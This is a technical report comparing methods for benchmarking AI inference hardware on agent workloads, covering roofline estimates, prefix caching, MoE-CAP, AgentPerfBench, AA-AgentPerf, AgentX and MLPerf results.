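Manufacturers have begun to sell systems of this kind. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes one that uses Amazon's Trainium3 chips for prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 for decode, and another in which NVIDIA pairs its Vera Rubin chips with Groq 3 LPX racks for decode. TEAS covers Cerebras hardware, but if it times a CS-3 on whole agent tasks, the result could undervalue the machine for customers who will use it only for decode. EPCC doesn't mention tests of mixed systems.

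Splitting may also keep older chips useful for longer. In *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems*, Asgar, Nguyen and Katti (2025) found that H100s combined with Intel's Gaudi 3 could match the total cost of a B200 system for some workloads, though they call the finding preliminary.

The calculated gap between prefill and decode probably exaggerates the benefit, however, because the calculation leaves out prefix caching. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports that each turn adds a few hundred new tokens and that over 95% of the input comes from the cache. If 95% of a 12,929-token prompt is cached, 646 tokens remain, and their intensity on the 4,096-column matrix is about 490. At 98%, 259 tokens remain and the intensity falls to about 230, below the H100's dividing line. Decode with 80 agents has an intensity of 77 on the same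 matrix, so the gap shrinks to between three- and sixfold.

Splitting also adds delay, because the KV cache has to be sent between the chips. Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, sending the 4.3 GB cache of a 32,768-token session would take 86 milliseconds. Keeping a copy on both chips would avoid most of that delay but use twice the memory.

### Why the workload can reverse the ranking

Suppose a buyer is choosing between an H100 and an invented chip with half its arithmetic speed and twice its bandwidth. The buyer plans to run LLaMA-3.1-8B for one user at a time. The roofline model gives these response times, leaving out the arithmetic of attention, which is small at these lengths:

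| Request | H100 | Invented chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: 187 tokens in, 299 out | 1.43 s | 0.72 s |
| Agent turn: 10,000 in, 32 out, nothing in the cache | 0.32 s | 0.40 s |
| Agent turn: 10,000 in, 32 out, all but 300 in the cache | 0.17 s | 0.09 s |

The invented chip is twice as fast for chat and nearly twice as fast for an agent whose cache is still available. It is slower for an agent whose cache is gone, unless the agent's reply is longer than about 60 tokens.

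A fixed-length test with the right lengths could reproduce any one row of this table, including the agent rows. But testers can't work out from a data sheet how often each row will occur. That depends on how quickly conversations grow, how much agents write and how many of them compete for memory, so testers have to run whole agent sessions to find out. This is the best argument for TEAS's natural workloads, provided that TEAS runs enough agents at once for them to compete for cache space.

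### What a data sheet leaves out

Real systems can fall far short of the roofline. According to *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), an AMD MI300X, a competitor to the H100, processed 10,000 to 13,000 prompt tokens per second with the model Qwen3-8B and prompts of 20,000 to 36,000 tokens. For an H100 and a model of similar size, the simple calculation gives 61,800 tokens per second, or roughly 40,000 once it includes attention, which adds substantial computation at these lengths. The chips and models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of it comes from software. New chips with immature software may fall even further below their specifications, so calculation is likely to overestimate the performance of the chips buyers know least about.

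Peak bandwidth can also be misleading, because two chips with the same total bandwidth may decode at different speeds. Singh points out that the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon and that the MI300X divides its arithmetic among eight, so not every part of the chip can reach all of the memory equally fast.

The roofline model also can't predict which idle sessions will lose their caches when memory runs out. On the MI300X, a mid-session turn with 21,600 tokens of context needed about 0.15 seconds of prefill with its cache intact and about two seconds without it.

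When memory runs out, other agents slow down too. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that when this happened, the share of input that came from the cache fell from about 98% to between 16% and 26%. Prefill still took less than 10% of total request time, but the extra work interrupted agents that were generating output, and average generation speed fell by up to 66%. An estimate that counted only the extra prefill time would have badly understated the slowdown.

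*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* explains that before common serving programs can look for a cached prompt, the CPU has to convert the entire text into tokens again. This takes longer as the conversation grows, even when the accelerator has only a few hundred new tokens to process, so the CPU accounts for a larger share of the time to first token as caching improves. The roofline model leaves out this CPU work, queueing and time spent waiting for tools.

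## What controlled load tests have measured

A load test sends a running model a planned stream of requests, times the replies, and repeats this with more requests at once. The tester chooses the requests, and the results reflect the effects of software, queues and full memory, which a data sheet leaves out. Two academic benchmarks of this kind are relevant to TEAS's design. MoE-CAP profiles cost, accuracy and performance together, and AgentPerfBench measures how much more agents demand of a GPU than chat does. EPCC's announcement does not present either as part of TEAS.

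### An Edinburgh benchmark with an ARIA grant

*MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests the programs that serve mixture-of-experts models. It was presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and most of its authors work at Edinburgh. Both the paper and the project's code repository, Auto-CAP's *MoE-CAP*, acknowledge an ARIA grant titled "Scaling Compute: AI at 1/1000th the cost. Technical Area 4 Benchmarking".

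ARIA's February 2025 call sought proposals only for Technical Area 4, the benchmarking part of the programme, and offered a single award. Edinburgh researchers therefore very probably won that call. TEAS has the same funder, programme and university, so it is more likely to be the work ARIA commissioned. This is still an inference, because the grant's title does not name TEAS.

### A price for the whole machine

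Cost comparisons often count only the GPU. Jiang and colleagues object that this no longer fits mixture-of-experts models, because a program can keep rarely used experts in cheap main memory or give some of the arithmetic to the CPU. Their cost model covers processors, memory and the links between them. In practice a buyer pays for five things:

hardware price = GPU + CPU + motherboard + main memory + solid-state storage

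The GPU's price includes its own fast memory and its direct links to other GPUs, while the motherboard's includes the slower links to everything else. The model then adds the electricity that the processors and links use, and spreads the total over every token the machine generates in its life:

cost per token = (hardware price + energy used × electricity price) ÷ (tokens per second × lifetime in seconds)

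Jiang and colleagues put the price of a server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs at about $176,000. If the server runs for four years, draws 6 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and generates 5,000 tokens per second, electricity adds about $21,000, and a million tokens cost 31 cents. If it had too little work and averaged only 1,250 tokens per second, a million tokens would cost nearly $1.25.

Parts other than the GPUs can add to a server's price and power use. If the model ran entirely on the GPUs, a weaker CPU and less memory would save $20,000 on that server. If a program uses the CPU, the CPU can draw nearly as much power as another GPU. One AMD server processor peaks at 280 watts, compared with 300 watts for a workstation GPU.

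These formulas have no term for cooling or staff, or for rent, which TEAS's cost model does cover.

### Counting only the parameters in use

Engineers often judge a serving program by how much of the chip's memory bandwidth it uses during decode. The usual formula assumes that the chip fetches every parameter at every step, which is wrong for a mixture-of-experts model. Jiang and colleagues replace it with sparse memory bandwidth utilisation:

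S-MBU = (A + K) ÷ (t × B)

where

- A is the size of the parameters that the batch uses in one step, meaning the attention parameters of every layer plus each expert that receives at least one token;
- K is the size of the KV caches;
- t is the time per output token;
- B is the chip's peak memory bandwidth.

In an invented example, a 100 GB model uses 30 GB of its parameters and reads 6 GB of caches in a step that takes 20 milliseconds. The chip has a peak bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, so it could move at most 80 GB in that time. S-MBU is therefore 36 ÷ 80, or 45%. The usual formula counts all 100 GB of parameters plus the caches and gives about 132%, which is impossible.

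The matching measure for arithmetic is sparse model FLOPS utilisation:

S-MFU = (T × F) ÷ P

Here T is the number of tokens per second, P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and F is the number of operations per token. Each mixture-of-experts layer contributes the following to F:

F_attention + 2 × N_router + 2 × k × N_expert

The router is the small component that picks experts for each token. N_router and N_expert are the numbers of parameters in the router and in one expert, and k is the number of experts that process each token. A tester can read k from the model's configuration file, but A depends on which experts the router picks for a given text, so MoE-CAP records the router's choices while the model runs.

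On Mixtral-8x7B, the usual bandwidth formula overstated memory use by more than 260%, while S-MBU came within 1% of the measured value. Jiang and colleagues report that S-MFU agrees with measurements to within 0.05%, but these are percentage points on utilisation figures below 1%, so the evidence for S-MFU is weaker than it looks. With one request, a profiler measured 0.08% utilisation and S-MFU gave 0.06%, a quarter too low.

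Measures like these could help TEAS distinguish the quality of a newer chip's hardware from the immaturity of its software. Qwen3-235B-A22B used about 15% of the available bandwidth when run with the SGLang serving program on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. Better software might make a new chip with a similar figure much faster, but it would not do the same for one already at 80%. EPCC does not say whether TEAS reports either measure.

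### One user or a thousand

The number of users a model serves can greatly change the hardware it needs. DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for one request. In a batch of 1,000, the requests together use every expert, so the chip has to fetch all 671 billion. In their conference slides, Jiang and colleagues calculate that generating 10 tokens per second for one user takes 1,040 GB per second of bandwidth, while the same speed for each of 1,000 users takes 13,719 GB per second, about 13 times as much.

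The larger figure is doubtful, and the paper gives 18,901 instead. At two bytes per parameter, fetching the parameters alone takes 740 GB per second for one user and 13,420 for 1,000. The slides' totals therefore seem to leave about 300 GB per second for everything else in both cases, although 1,000 users have 1,000 KV caches to read. If DeepSeek-R1's cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V2's, reading the caches of 1,000 agents with 27,000 tokens each would add more than 18,000 GB per second.

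Jiang and colleagues also conclude that a consumer graphics card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 could serve one user, with most of the experts stored outside the card. That seems optimistic, because the active parameters alone take 74 GB at this precision, and they put the memory of consumer GPUs at 48 GB or less. Much of the data would have to travel over links far slower than the card's own memory.

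A small team's coding agents would fall between these extremes. In a batch of eight requests from a set of maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 used 18.44% of its parameters. That meant fetching about 2.3% of the model per token, compared with 5.5% for a single request, so batching cut parameter traffic per token by a factor of 2.4. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the factor would have been eight. A buyer who had results only for one user and for a thousand could easily misjudge the cost of serving eight.

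### Why the unit of cost matters

MoE-CAP plots each serving program on a chart with axes for cost, accuracy and performance. Jiang and colleagues argue that current programs typically do well on two of these by doing worse on the third.

In one comparison, three programs ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on NVIDIA A5000 GPUs to answer school maths questions from the GSM8K set. SGLang was fastest, at 0.058 seconds per token, and needed the most expensive hardware. MoE-Infinity, which keeps experts in main memory until the model needs them, matched SGLang's accuracy of 91.1% on hardware that cost nearly 60% less, but took 0.15 seconds per token. K-Transformers was cheaper and faster than MoE-Infinity but less accurate.

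These results fit the argument if cost means the purchase price. But a machine that costs 40% as much and takes 2.6 times as long saves no money per token if both machines run one request at a time around the clock.

Systems can also rank differently on power than on energy per token. On H20 GPUs with the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, MoE-Infinity drew the least power and was the most accurate. SGLang with the parameters rounded to eight bits drew 2.7 times as much power but generated tokens more than 75 times as fast, so it used about one twenty-eighth of the energy per token. Its accuracy was 92.2%. Jiang and colleagues recommend MoE-Infinity to users who care about accuracy and power. That makes sense for users with a limited power supply, but not for those paying for the electricity used by a large job. TEAS would avoid this ambiguity if it reported both cost and energy per finished task.

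### Accuracy as a result or as a check

MoE-CAP treats accuracy, such as the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones, as a result in its own right. According to EPCC, TEAS uses accuracy only to check that a run finished cleanly.

The benchmarks differ partly because they compare different things. MoE-CAP compares programs, some of which round a model's parameters to save memory, so lost accuracy is one of their drawbacks. TEAS compares hardware, and if every chip ran the same model at the same precision, accuracy should hardly change and checking it would be enough.

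Measuring accuracy also takes much less time in MoE-CAP. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Jiang and colleagues report a score of 90.1% with a standard error of 0.8 points, which implies about 1,300 questions. The model answers each in one reply. Running 1,300 agent tasks, with dozens of turns each, on every combination of chip and model would take far longer.

If chips run a model at different precisions, a buyer needs the measured accuracy, because a run can finish normally and still give worse answers. TEAS could measure accuracy on short questions at each precision and use the agent tasks only for timing. This would miss small errors that build up over a long task, but it would catch chip settings that clearly made the model less accurate.

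### Coding agents compared with chat

MoE-CAP's tests use single questions, so they can't be used to measure what happens when prompts grow from turn to turn. Lau and colleagues built AgentPerfBench to measure this. They took recorded sessions from three sets of agent tasks: SWE-Bench, in which agents fix bugs in public code; TerminalBench, in which they work at a command line; and OSWorld, in which they operate a desktop computer. They used ordinary chats for comparison. The tests ran on two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the H100 and A100, and two consumer cards, the RTX 3090 and RTX 2080 Ti.

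The test program keeps a set number of requests in progress. When one finishes, the program sends another request or the next turn of the session, with no pause for tools. Lau and colleagues raise this number until the server's rate of completed requests stops increasing. They call this point saturation and measure the server there, because a test at one arbitrary load may understate what the hardware can do.

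They found the following at saturation on H100s, with up to 80 requests in progress. Times are medians.

| Model (number of H100s) | First token, chat | First token, coding agent | Requests per second, chat | Requests per second, coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (1) | 343 ms | 11,719 ms | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (1) | 953 ms | 6,954 ms | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2) | 1,518 ms | 2,729 ms | 6.0 | 5.3 |
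| gpt-oss-20b (1) | 267 ms | 2,224 ms | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2) | 224 ms | 2,072 ms | 11.0 | 13.6 |

With LLaMA-3.1-8B, coding agents waited 34 times as long as chat users for the first token, and the server completed less than a fifth as many requests. The time per output token rose from 9.4 to 227 milliseconds. At those speeds, a typical turn with 32 output tokens would take almost 19 seconds, and a 50-turn session would take about 16 minutes, not counting the time tools take to run. Few people would run an interactive agent at that load, so buyers also need results from below saturation.

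The likely cause is a memory shortage. Lau and colleagues calculate that the parameters and caches for coding agents exceed the H100's 80 GB before 40 requests are in progress, and that 80 requests would need 155 GB. But they did not measure how often the server discarded cached results, so this explanation is untested.

The gpt-oss models had higher throughput for coding agents than for chat. This is probably partly because they use only four experts per token, which reduces the computation needed for long prompts, and store most of their parameters at about four bits each, which leaves more memory for caches. Coding agents waited more than eight times as long as chat users for the first token, but their replies are so short that the server could finish more of their requests each second.

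This result also depends on whether throughput is measured in requests or output tokens. In these profiles, the median chat reply has 246 tokens and the median coding-agent reply has 32. Multiplying these medians by requests per second suggests that gpt-oss-20b generated roughly 3,800 tokens per second for chat and 530 for coding agents. Agents therefore look much harder to serve than chat when measured by output tokens, but slightly easier when measured by requests.

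The 34-fold delay is also unusually large. In 40 matched comparisons of single requests, with 80 requests in progress, the first token took a median of 2.8 times as long to arrive for a coding agent's planning request as for a chat message. The time per output token was 1.3 times as long.

The same H100 completed almost seven times as many coding-agent requests per second with gpt-oss-20b as with LLaMA-3.1-8B. For TEAS, the choice of model therefore matters as much as the choice of workload, and averaging over models would hide such a difference.

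AgentPerfBench probably understates the difficulty of the longest sessions. Its tests of LLaMA-3.1-8B cut sessions off at 32,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the median request in SemiAnalysis' recordings. Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis both now have tests that replay agent sessions, although Lau and colleagues write that no public benchmark covers agents.

### Beyond saturation

Lau and colleagues also compared throughput with 200 and 320 requests in progress, and here their summary is more dramatic than their data. They conclude that agent workloads lose 43–76% of their throughput while chat keeps improving. Those losses come from four chosen examples. The full set of matched groups, each with the same workload, model, hardware and software, looks like this:

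| Change in throughput from 200 to 320 requests | Agent groups (66) |
|---|---|
| Fell by more than 10% | 15 |
| Stayed within 10% | 41 |
| Rose by more than 10% | 10 |

Among the 63 chat groups, throughput rose by a median of 11%, and 33 groups gained more than 10%. On this evidence, agents reach their limit sooner than chat, but most level off and fewer than a quarter decline sharply.

One of the chat examples also looks doubtful. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on an H100, throughput rose 224%, from 9.6 to 31.2 requests per second, when the number of requests kept in progress rose from 200 to 320. This implies that the average time per request fell from about 21 seconds to about 10. Requests shouldn't finish twice as fast on a busier machine, so something other than the GPU may have slowed the earlier run.

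Some systems do decline sharply under load, though. In a stress test for MoE-CAP, Jiang and colleagues sent steadily more requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B, using request patterns recorded on Microsoft's Azure cloud. SGLang's use of memory bandwidth peaked at 54.5%, compared with 16.7% for MoE-Infinity. After three and a half minutes, SGLang had run short of memory and its bandwidth use had fallen to 11.6%, below MoE-Infinity's 14.0%. A test that stopped after one minute would have shown SGLang well ahead. TEAS therefore needs to publish how many agents were running for each result, and preferably results for several different numbers of agents.

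### Whether the words in a prompt matter

TEAS's natural prompts differ from artificial ones in their words as well as their lengths, and the evidence on the two is different.

Lau and colleagues tested whether synthetic requests could stand in for recorded ones. They replaced the text of real SWE-Bench sessions with artificial code-like text of the same length, then compared response times with those from replaying the real sessions. The tests ran LLaMA-3.1-8B on one H100, with five requests in progress at a time.

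| Synthetic version | Average error, all turns | Average error, turns 10–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session begins with different text | 21.6% | 31.1% |
| Same, with prefix caching off | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| All sessions begin with the same 1,024 tokens | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Real coding agents usually begin with the same instructions and list of tools, so prefix caching works across sessions as well as within them. Once the synthetic sessions also shared an opening, their response times nearly matched those of the real sessions. Lau and colleagues attribute the mismatch to prefix caching but don't explain why the error was largest in late turns, when each session's own opening should already have been in the cache.

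*A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) gives a reason to expect this result: prefix caches compare token IDs and ignore what the tokens mean. It also says that synthetic requests have the advantage of letting a tester set the exact amount of shared text and verify it before the run. If the shared text is subtly wrong, the test still produces plausible response times, but they are the times for an empty cache.

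The evidence for synthetic text comes from a dense model that generates one token at a time, and it probably does not extend much further. Many servers now use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so speed depends on how predictable the text is. Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues found in *SPEED-Bench* (2026) that random tokens overstated throughput by 23% on average with this technique. Some models treated the input as noise and replied with a stock phrase that was easy to predict.

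Abramovich and colleagues at NVIDIA also found that random tokens can send too much of a mixture-of-experts model's work to a few experts, which distorts its speed even without speculative decoding. This is a reason for caution about AgentPerfBench's comparison of 200 and 320 requests, which used synthetic requests and included mixture-of-experts models. It is also a sound reason for TEAS to use real text with current models.

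### The case for and against fixed lengths

The synthetic test by Lau and colleagues shows that artificial text can work when the lengths, the growth of the conversation and the shared opening are right. Because all three versions took their lengths from real sessions, the test does not show how large the error would be if every request had the same lengths, say 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

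A simple calculation suggests that load tests with fixed session lengths can miss slowdowns caused by memory shortages. An H100 running LLaMA-3.1-8B has room for about 488,000 tokens of KV cache. Thirty sessions of exactly 16,000 tokens need 480,000, so they always fit. If each session is instead equally likely to have 2,000 or 30,000 tokens, the average is still 16,000, but the cache overflows whenever 16 or more sessions are long, which happens about 43% of the time.

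But a tester could get natural lengths without natural text by drawing the lengths from recorded sessions, as AgentPerfBench does, and would see the same overflow. SPEED-Bench instead cuts or pads real text to fixed lengths between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so that a tester can study the effect of length while keeping the text realistic.

Fixed-length tests remain useful for finding out why a chip is slow. If two chips process identical requests and one takes twice as long over prefill, the tester knows to examine how that chip handles prefill. In a live agent session, the delay could also come from a longer conversation, a discarded cache or a slow tool. The maker of a new chip can also run a fixed-length test before the chip's software can handle a full agent.

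Auto-CAP, from MoE-CAP's developers, has a fixed-length mode that skips the accuracy measurement and uses 4,000 or 13,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It repeats or cuts text from an ordinary question set to reach the required length. Its input-to-output ratios of 4:1 and 13:1 are far below the 228:1 of the median coding-agent request in the H100 tests above.

Testers can also control the load while keeping the structure of real sessions. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) describes a tool that replays recorded agent requests in their original dependency order but lets the tester change how often new sessions arrive or how many run at once. By default, it treats tool times as unaffected by how busy the server is, since tools usually run on another machine. That assumption would not suit TEAS if its tools shared a CPU with the program that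 serves the model. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a related approach that stores synthetic and recorded sessions in the same format, so the same test software handles both.

For a buyer, it matters more that a test ranks machines in the right order than that each result is accurate to within a few per cent. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) found that three ways of managing a KV cache ranked in the same order under synthetic agent sessions as under real ones, at every memory size tested. This is some evidence that synthetic sessions could also rank machines correctly, but chips differ in many more ways than these policies, which all managed the same kind of cache.

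The most useful evidence for TEAS's choice would be to run fixed-length requests and natural agent sessions on the same set of chips and check whether the chips' ranking changes. Lau and colleagues' synthetic test used a single GPU, so it could not have shown such a change. MoE-CAP's code already includes a fixed-length mode and TEAS has the natural workloads, so researchers at Edinburgh are well placed to make the comparison.

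## What replayed sessions and live agent runs show

A benchmark can use whole agent sessions in two ways. In a replay, test software sends a machine the prompts from a recorded session in order, pausing where the original agent waited for a tool. The software times each reply but doesn't act on it, because the next prompt is already in the recording. In a live run, the agent opens files and runs tests, and each prompt depends on what happened before. A slow CPU therefore lengthens a live run, but not a replay whose pauses the tester set in advance.

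EPCC checks that runs finish cleanly, which suggests that TEAS uses live agents. EPCC also reports the time spent waiting for tools separately. This suggests live agents too, because in a replay that time would mostly reflect the tester's settings.

### How AA-AgentPerf replays coding sessions

AA-AgentPerf replays sessions of up to 200 turns in which agents fixed issues in public code. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (12 June 2026) explains the original procedure. Each simulated agent works through one session after another, pausing after each tool call for a time drawn from real tool durations. The test software doubles the number of agents until the machine misses a speed target, then narrows the range to find the largest number that passes. For example, if eight agents pass and 16 fail, it tries 12 next.

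Artificial Analysis based the targets on speeds that commercial AI services already offer. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, the easiest level required 20 tokens per second and a first token within 10 seconds. The middle level required 60 tokens per second and a first token within five seconds, and the hardest required 180 tokens per second and a first token within three seconds. A machine passed if at least three-quarters of its replies reached the required speed and 95% began within the time limit.

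The rules allow the optimisations that commercial services use, such as prefix caching, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode. Artificial Analysis says it verifies accuracy, but neither the launch article nor the current methodology explains how this check works or how much accuracy a system may lose. Manufacturers can tune their systems on 500 sample sessions, which average 38 prompts each, but Artificial Analysis keeps the full set private so that nobody can tune for the test itself.

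### Who tuned the machines

The first results covered NVIDIA and AMD systems running DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, served far more agents than its older Hopper generation, and full racks did better than single servers.

In its own account of its figures, NVIDIA reports that a rack of GB300 chips served 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. That is about 24 times as many, although NVIDIA's headline claim is "up to 20x". Per GPU, the figures were 57.5 and 1.4 agents. NVIDIA also lists the three speed targets as 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second. These don't match the targets in the launch article, and NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference.

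NVIDIA submitted the software settings for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis chose the settings for the H200 and AMD's MI355X itself. It warns that those two may have more room for improvement. A newer chip with more memory should serve many more agents, but part of the 24-fold gap may come from this difference in tuning.

TEAS will face the same problem. If its researchers tune every machine, the results will depend partly on how well they know each one, and they will probably know NVIDIA's software best. If manufacturers do the tuning, the company with the most engineers has an advantage. Artificial Analysis publishes the settings behind each result and names whoever submitted them, and TEAS could do the same.

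### From a maximum number of agents to a curve

The main measure at launch was the number of agents a machine could serve per megawatt of accelerator power. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced it with a curve of total throughput against the speed each agent gets. The software now tests each system at a fixed set of agent counts. Each test lasts until at least 30 sessions have finished, every agent has completed at least three, and the machine has run at a steady load for ten minutes. The curve leaves out any result that other settings on the same system beat on both throughput and speed.

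This helps buyers whose needs fall between the old targets, such as someone who needs 100 tokens per second and previously had to guess from results at 60 and 180. The change also brings AA-AgentPerf closer to TEAS's position that no single score can identify the best machine.

In the new throughput figure, Artificial Analysis counts input tokens as well as output tokens, including input read from the cache. The mean input is about 27,000 tokens and, according to the *AA-AgentPerf* results page, the median output is about 150. For a request with those lengths, output makes up about 0.6% of the total, so a machine with a reported throughput of a million tokens per second might be generating only about 5,500 output tokens per second. The figure can still be used to compare machines that replay the same sessions, but it can't be compared with results from benchmarks that count only output.

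### AgentX and the shape of a session

SemiAnalysis released AgentX on 24 August 2026. It publishes all its sessions, so it had to remove the users' prompts and code first. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes four stages:

1. Volunteers sent their Claude Code traffic through a program that recorded the timing, the token counts and which agent made each request.
2. SemiAnalysis deleted the text and replaced each block of 64 input tokens with a code that depends on the block and everything before it. Two prompts that begin with the same text therefore have matching codes up to the point where they diverge.
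3. The test software fills the blocks with synthetic text, giving matching blocks the same text. This preserves the original pattern of prefix caching. It also restores the pauses for tools and the branches where an agent started helpers, or "subagents".
4. The software starts each session at a point 25–75% of the way through, sends some requests to fill the cache, and then measures the machine for an hour.

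Synthetic text can distort speculative decoding, so SemiAnalysis fixes how many predicted tokens each model accepts, using rates it measured for that model with SPEED-Bench.

The dataset has 393 sessions, and 44% of them include subagents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes them as internal sessions from SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm. Its staff may not use agents the way a bank or a hospital would, but the sessions do include long conversations, with prompts of up to nearly a million tokens.

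Machines in an AgentX test don't do exactly the same work, because a faster machine gets further through the sessions in an hour and receives a slightly different mix of requests. SemiAnalysis warns that this matters most with few agents. The mix can also differ considerably from the full dataset. The median request in SemiAnalysis's DeepSeek tests had 88,000 input tokens, compared with 142,000 in the dataset.

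### Results that depend on software

SemiAnalysis ran AgentX on more than 1,000 chips. The results as of 21 August 2026 don't support one ranking of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs:

| Model | Main result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | NVIDIA's B200 had just overtaken AMD's MI355X on performance per dollar |
| Kimi K3 | MI355X beat a GB300 rack on performance per dollar when replies took 40–60 seconds |
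| MiniMax M3 | NVIDIA led by a wide margin, and its single servers beat its racks on cost |
| Qwen3.5 397B | NVIDIA performed more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | NVIDIA was up to five times as cost-efficient at 150 tokens per second per user; AMD was ahead in part of the range with different software |

For Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, AMD's best results came from ATOM, the company's own serving program. NVIDIA's large leads for Qwen3.5 and GLM 5.3 came from tests where both companies' chips ran SGLang. Quilici and colleagues report that few AI laboratories want to use ATOM for live services because it lacks many features. A buyer's choice of chip may therefore depend on whether they can use ATOM, so TEAS should name the serving program beside every result.

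Software updates alone changed the DeepSeek result. The MI355X had matched the B200 on performance per dollar until improvements to vLLM, another serving program, put the B200 ahead. One change to SGLang raised AgentX throughput by 27% by avoiding unnecessary preparation for each new conversation length. Another raised it by 141%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 seconds to 59. With changes this large, EPCC would need to retest machines every few months or date its results clearly.

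Some differences do come from hardware. NVIDIA's B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, and a B300 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro could cache about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million on the B200. Cache space nearly doubled because the model's parameters take up the same amount of memory on both, so most of the extra memory went to caches. With 384 agents, the B300 found 91% of input tokens in its fast memory. With 196 agents, the B200 found only 73% there and fetched nearly 20% from the server's slower main memory. Even so, the two delivered similar performance for their total cost.

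SemiAnalysis also runs fixed-length tests on the same chips, so its results come close to the best test of TEAS's choice of natural workloads. When Kimi K3 came out, the MI355X handled short, single requests from the first day, but it was "completely unusable" with vLLM on long, multi-turn sessions during the first week. AMD had also spent six months improving a multi-server setup for requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. In AgentX, that setup helped only slightly at high throughput and reduced performance for users who needed fast replies. A buyer who saw only the fixed-length results would have expected much better performance in both cases.

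These cases are good evidence for testing with agent sessions, though they don't show how often the ranking of chips changes.

A fault in SGLang put cached results in the wrong places when prefill and decode ran on separate chips. In a test with a shared prompt of 127,500 tokens, the model found the right information in two of 128 attempts before the repair and all 128 after it. The faulty system would still have scored as fast on a speed test alone. SemiAnalysis runs separate accuracy tests for every AgentX result. TEAS's check for clean finishes would probably catch a fault this severe, since an agent that can't find what it read earlier is unlikely to complete its task.

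### MLPerf adds office work

MLCommons, the industry body behind MLPerf, added an agent benchmark to its inference tests in July 2026. *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark* (Xu, 2026) describes it from the viewpoint of Workato, a business-software company that supplied one of its two workloads. The benchmark contains more than 900 sessions and 30,000 turns. Two open models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, process them with up to 262,000 tokens of context. Like the current AA-AgentPerf, the benchmark plots total throughput against each user's progress. Accuracy checks at three levels stop a system from gaining speed by cutting answers short.

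One workload consists of coding tasks, and another, from Workato, consists of business processes. In Workato's, thousands of conversations begin with the same long list of tools, rules and policies but usually take few turns. The machine has to keep that one large shared list in memory, while coding agents fill the memory with separate histories. The business workload covers work that AA-AgentPerf and AgentX leave out, since both test only coding. Engineers from NVIDIA and Intel led the group that built the benchmark, with help from AMD. All three companies sell chips that the benchmark could be used to test, and Xu gives no results for any of them.

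Even an official benchmark, such as the older MLPerf inference tests, can leave a buyer without a clear comparison. MLCommons published version 6.0 on 1 April 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and test conditions, so their results are only partly comparable. Test conditions alone can change the results substantially. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 records with Blackwell Ultra platform*, four GB300 racks running DeepSeek-R1 produced about 2.49 million tokens per second in the "offline" test, where all requests are available from the start. They produced 1.56 million, or 38% less, in the "server" test, where requests arrive over time and replies must meet delay limits.

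### How long live agents wait for tools

The evidence on how much a real CPU slows an agent down comes from live runs, because replays can't show this. In recent studies, tools take from 2% to 90% of an agent's time, depending mainly on the task and the speed of the model.

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two mid-sized open models on a two-H100 server. Tools took 2–4% of the time on data-analysis questions, up to about 18% on coding and command-line tasks, and up to 29% on general questions that required web searches. The model took the rest.

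Other applications divide their time very differently. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten, from document search to software engineering. In five of them, work outside the language model took most of the time or about as much as the model. An agent that operated a desktop computer spent over 70% of its time on the desktop itself, and a machine-learning research agent spent 90% running experiments. Most of these applications used a commercial service for the language model, so the shares would change with a faster or slower service.

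Faster GPUs increase the share of an agent's time spent on tools. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran the same agents on two machines, repeating each workload five times. On the machine with the slower GPU, an RTX Pro 6000, a coding agent spent 38% of its time running code on one set of problems and 25% on another. With an H200, the share rose to as much as 65%. The share would rise from 38% to 65% if the model ran three times as fast and the code took as long as before. But the machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole change. Some of the researchers work at Intel, which sells CPUs. The largest model they used had 32 billion parameters, and larger models usually take longer to reply, which would reduce the share of time spent on tools.

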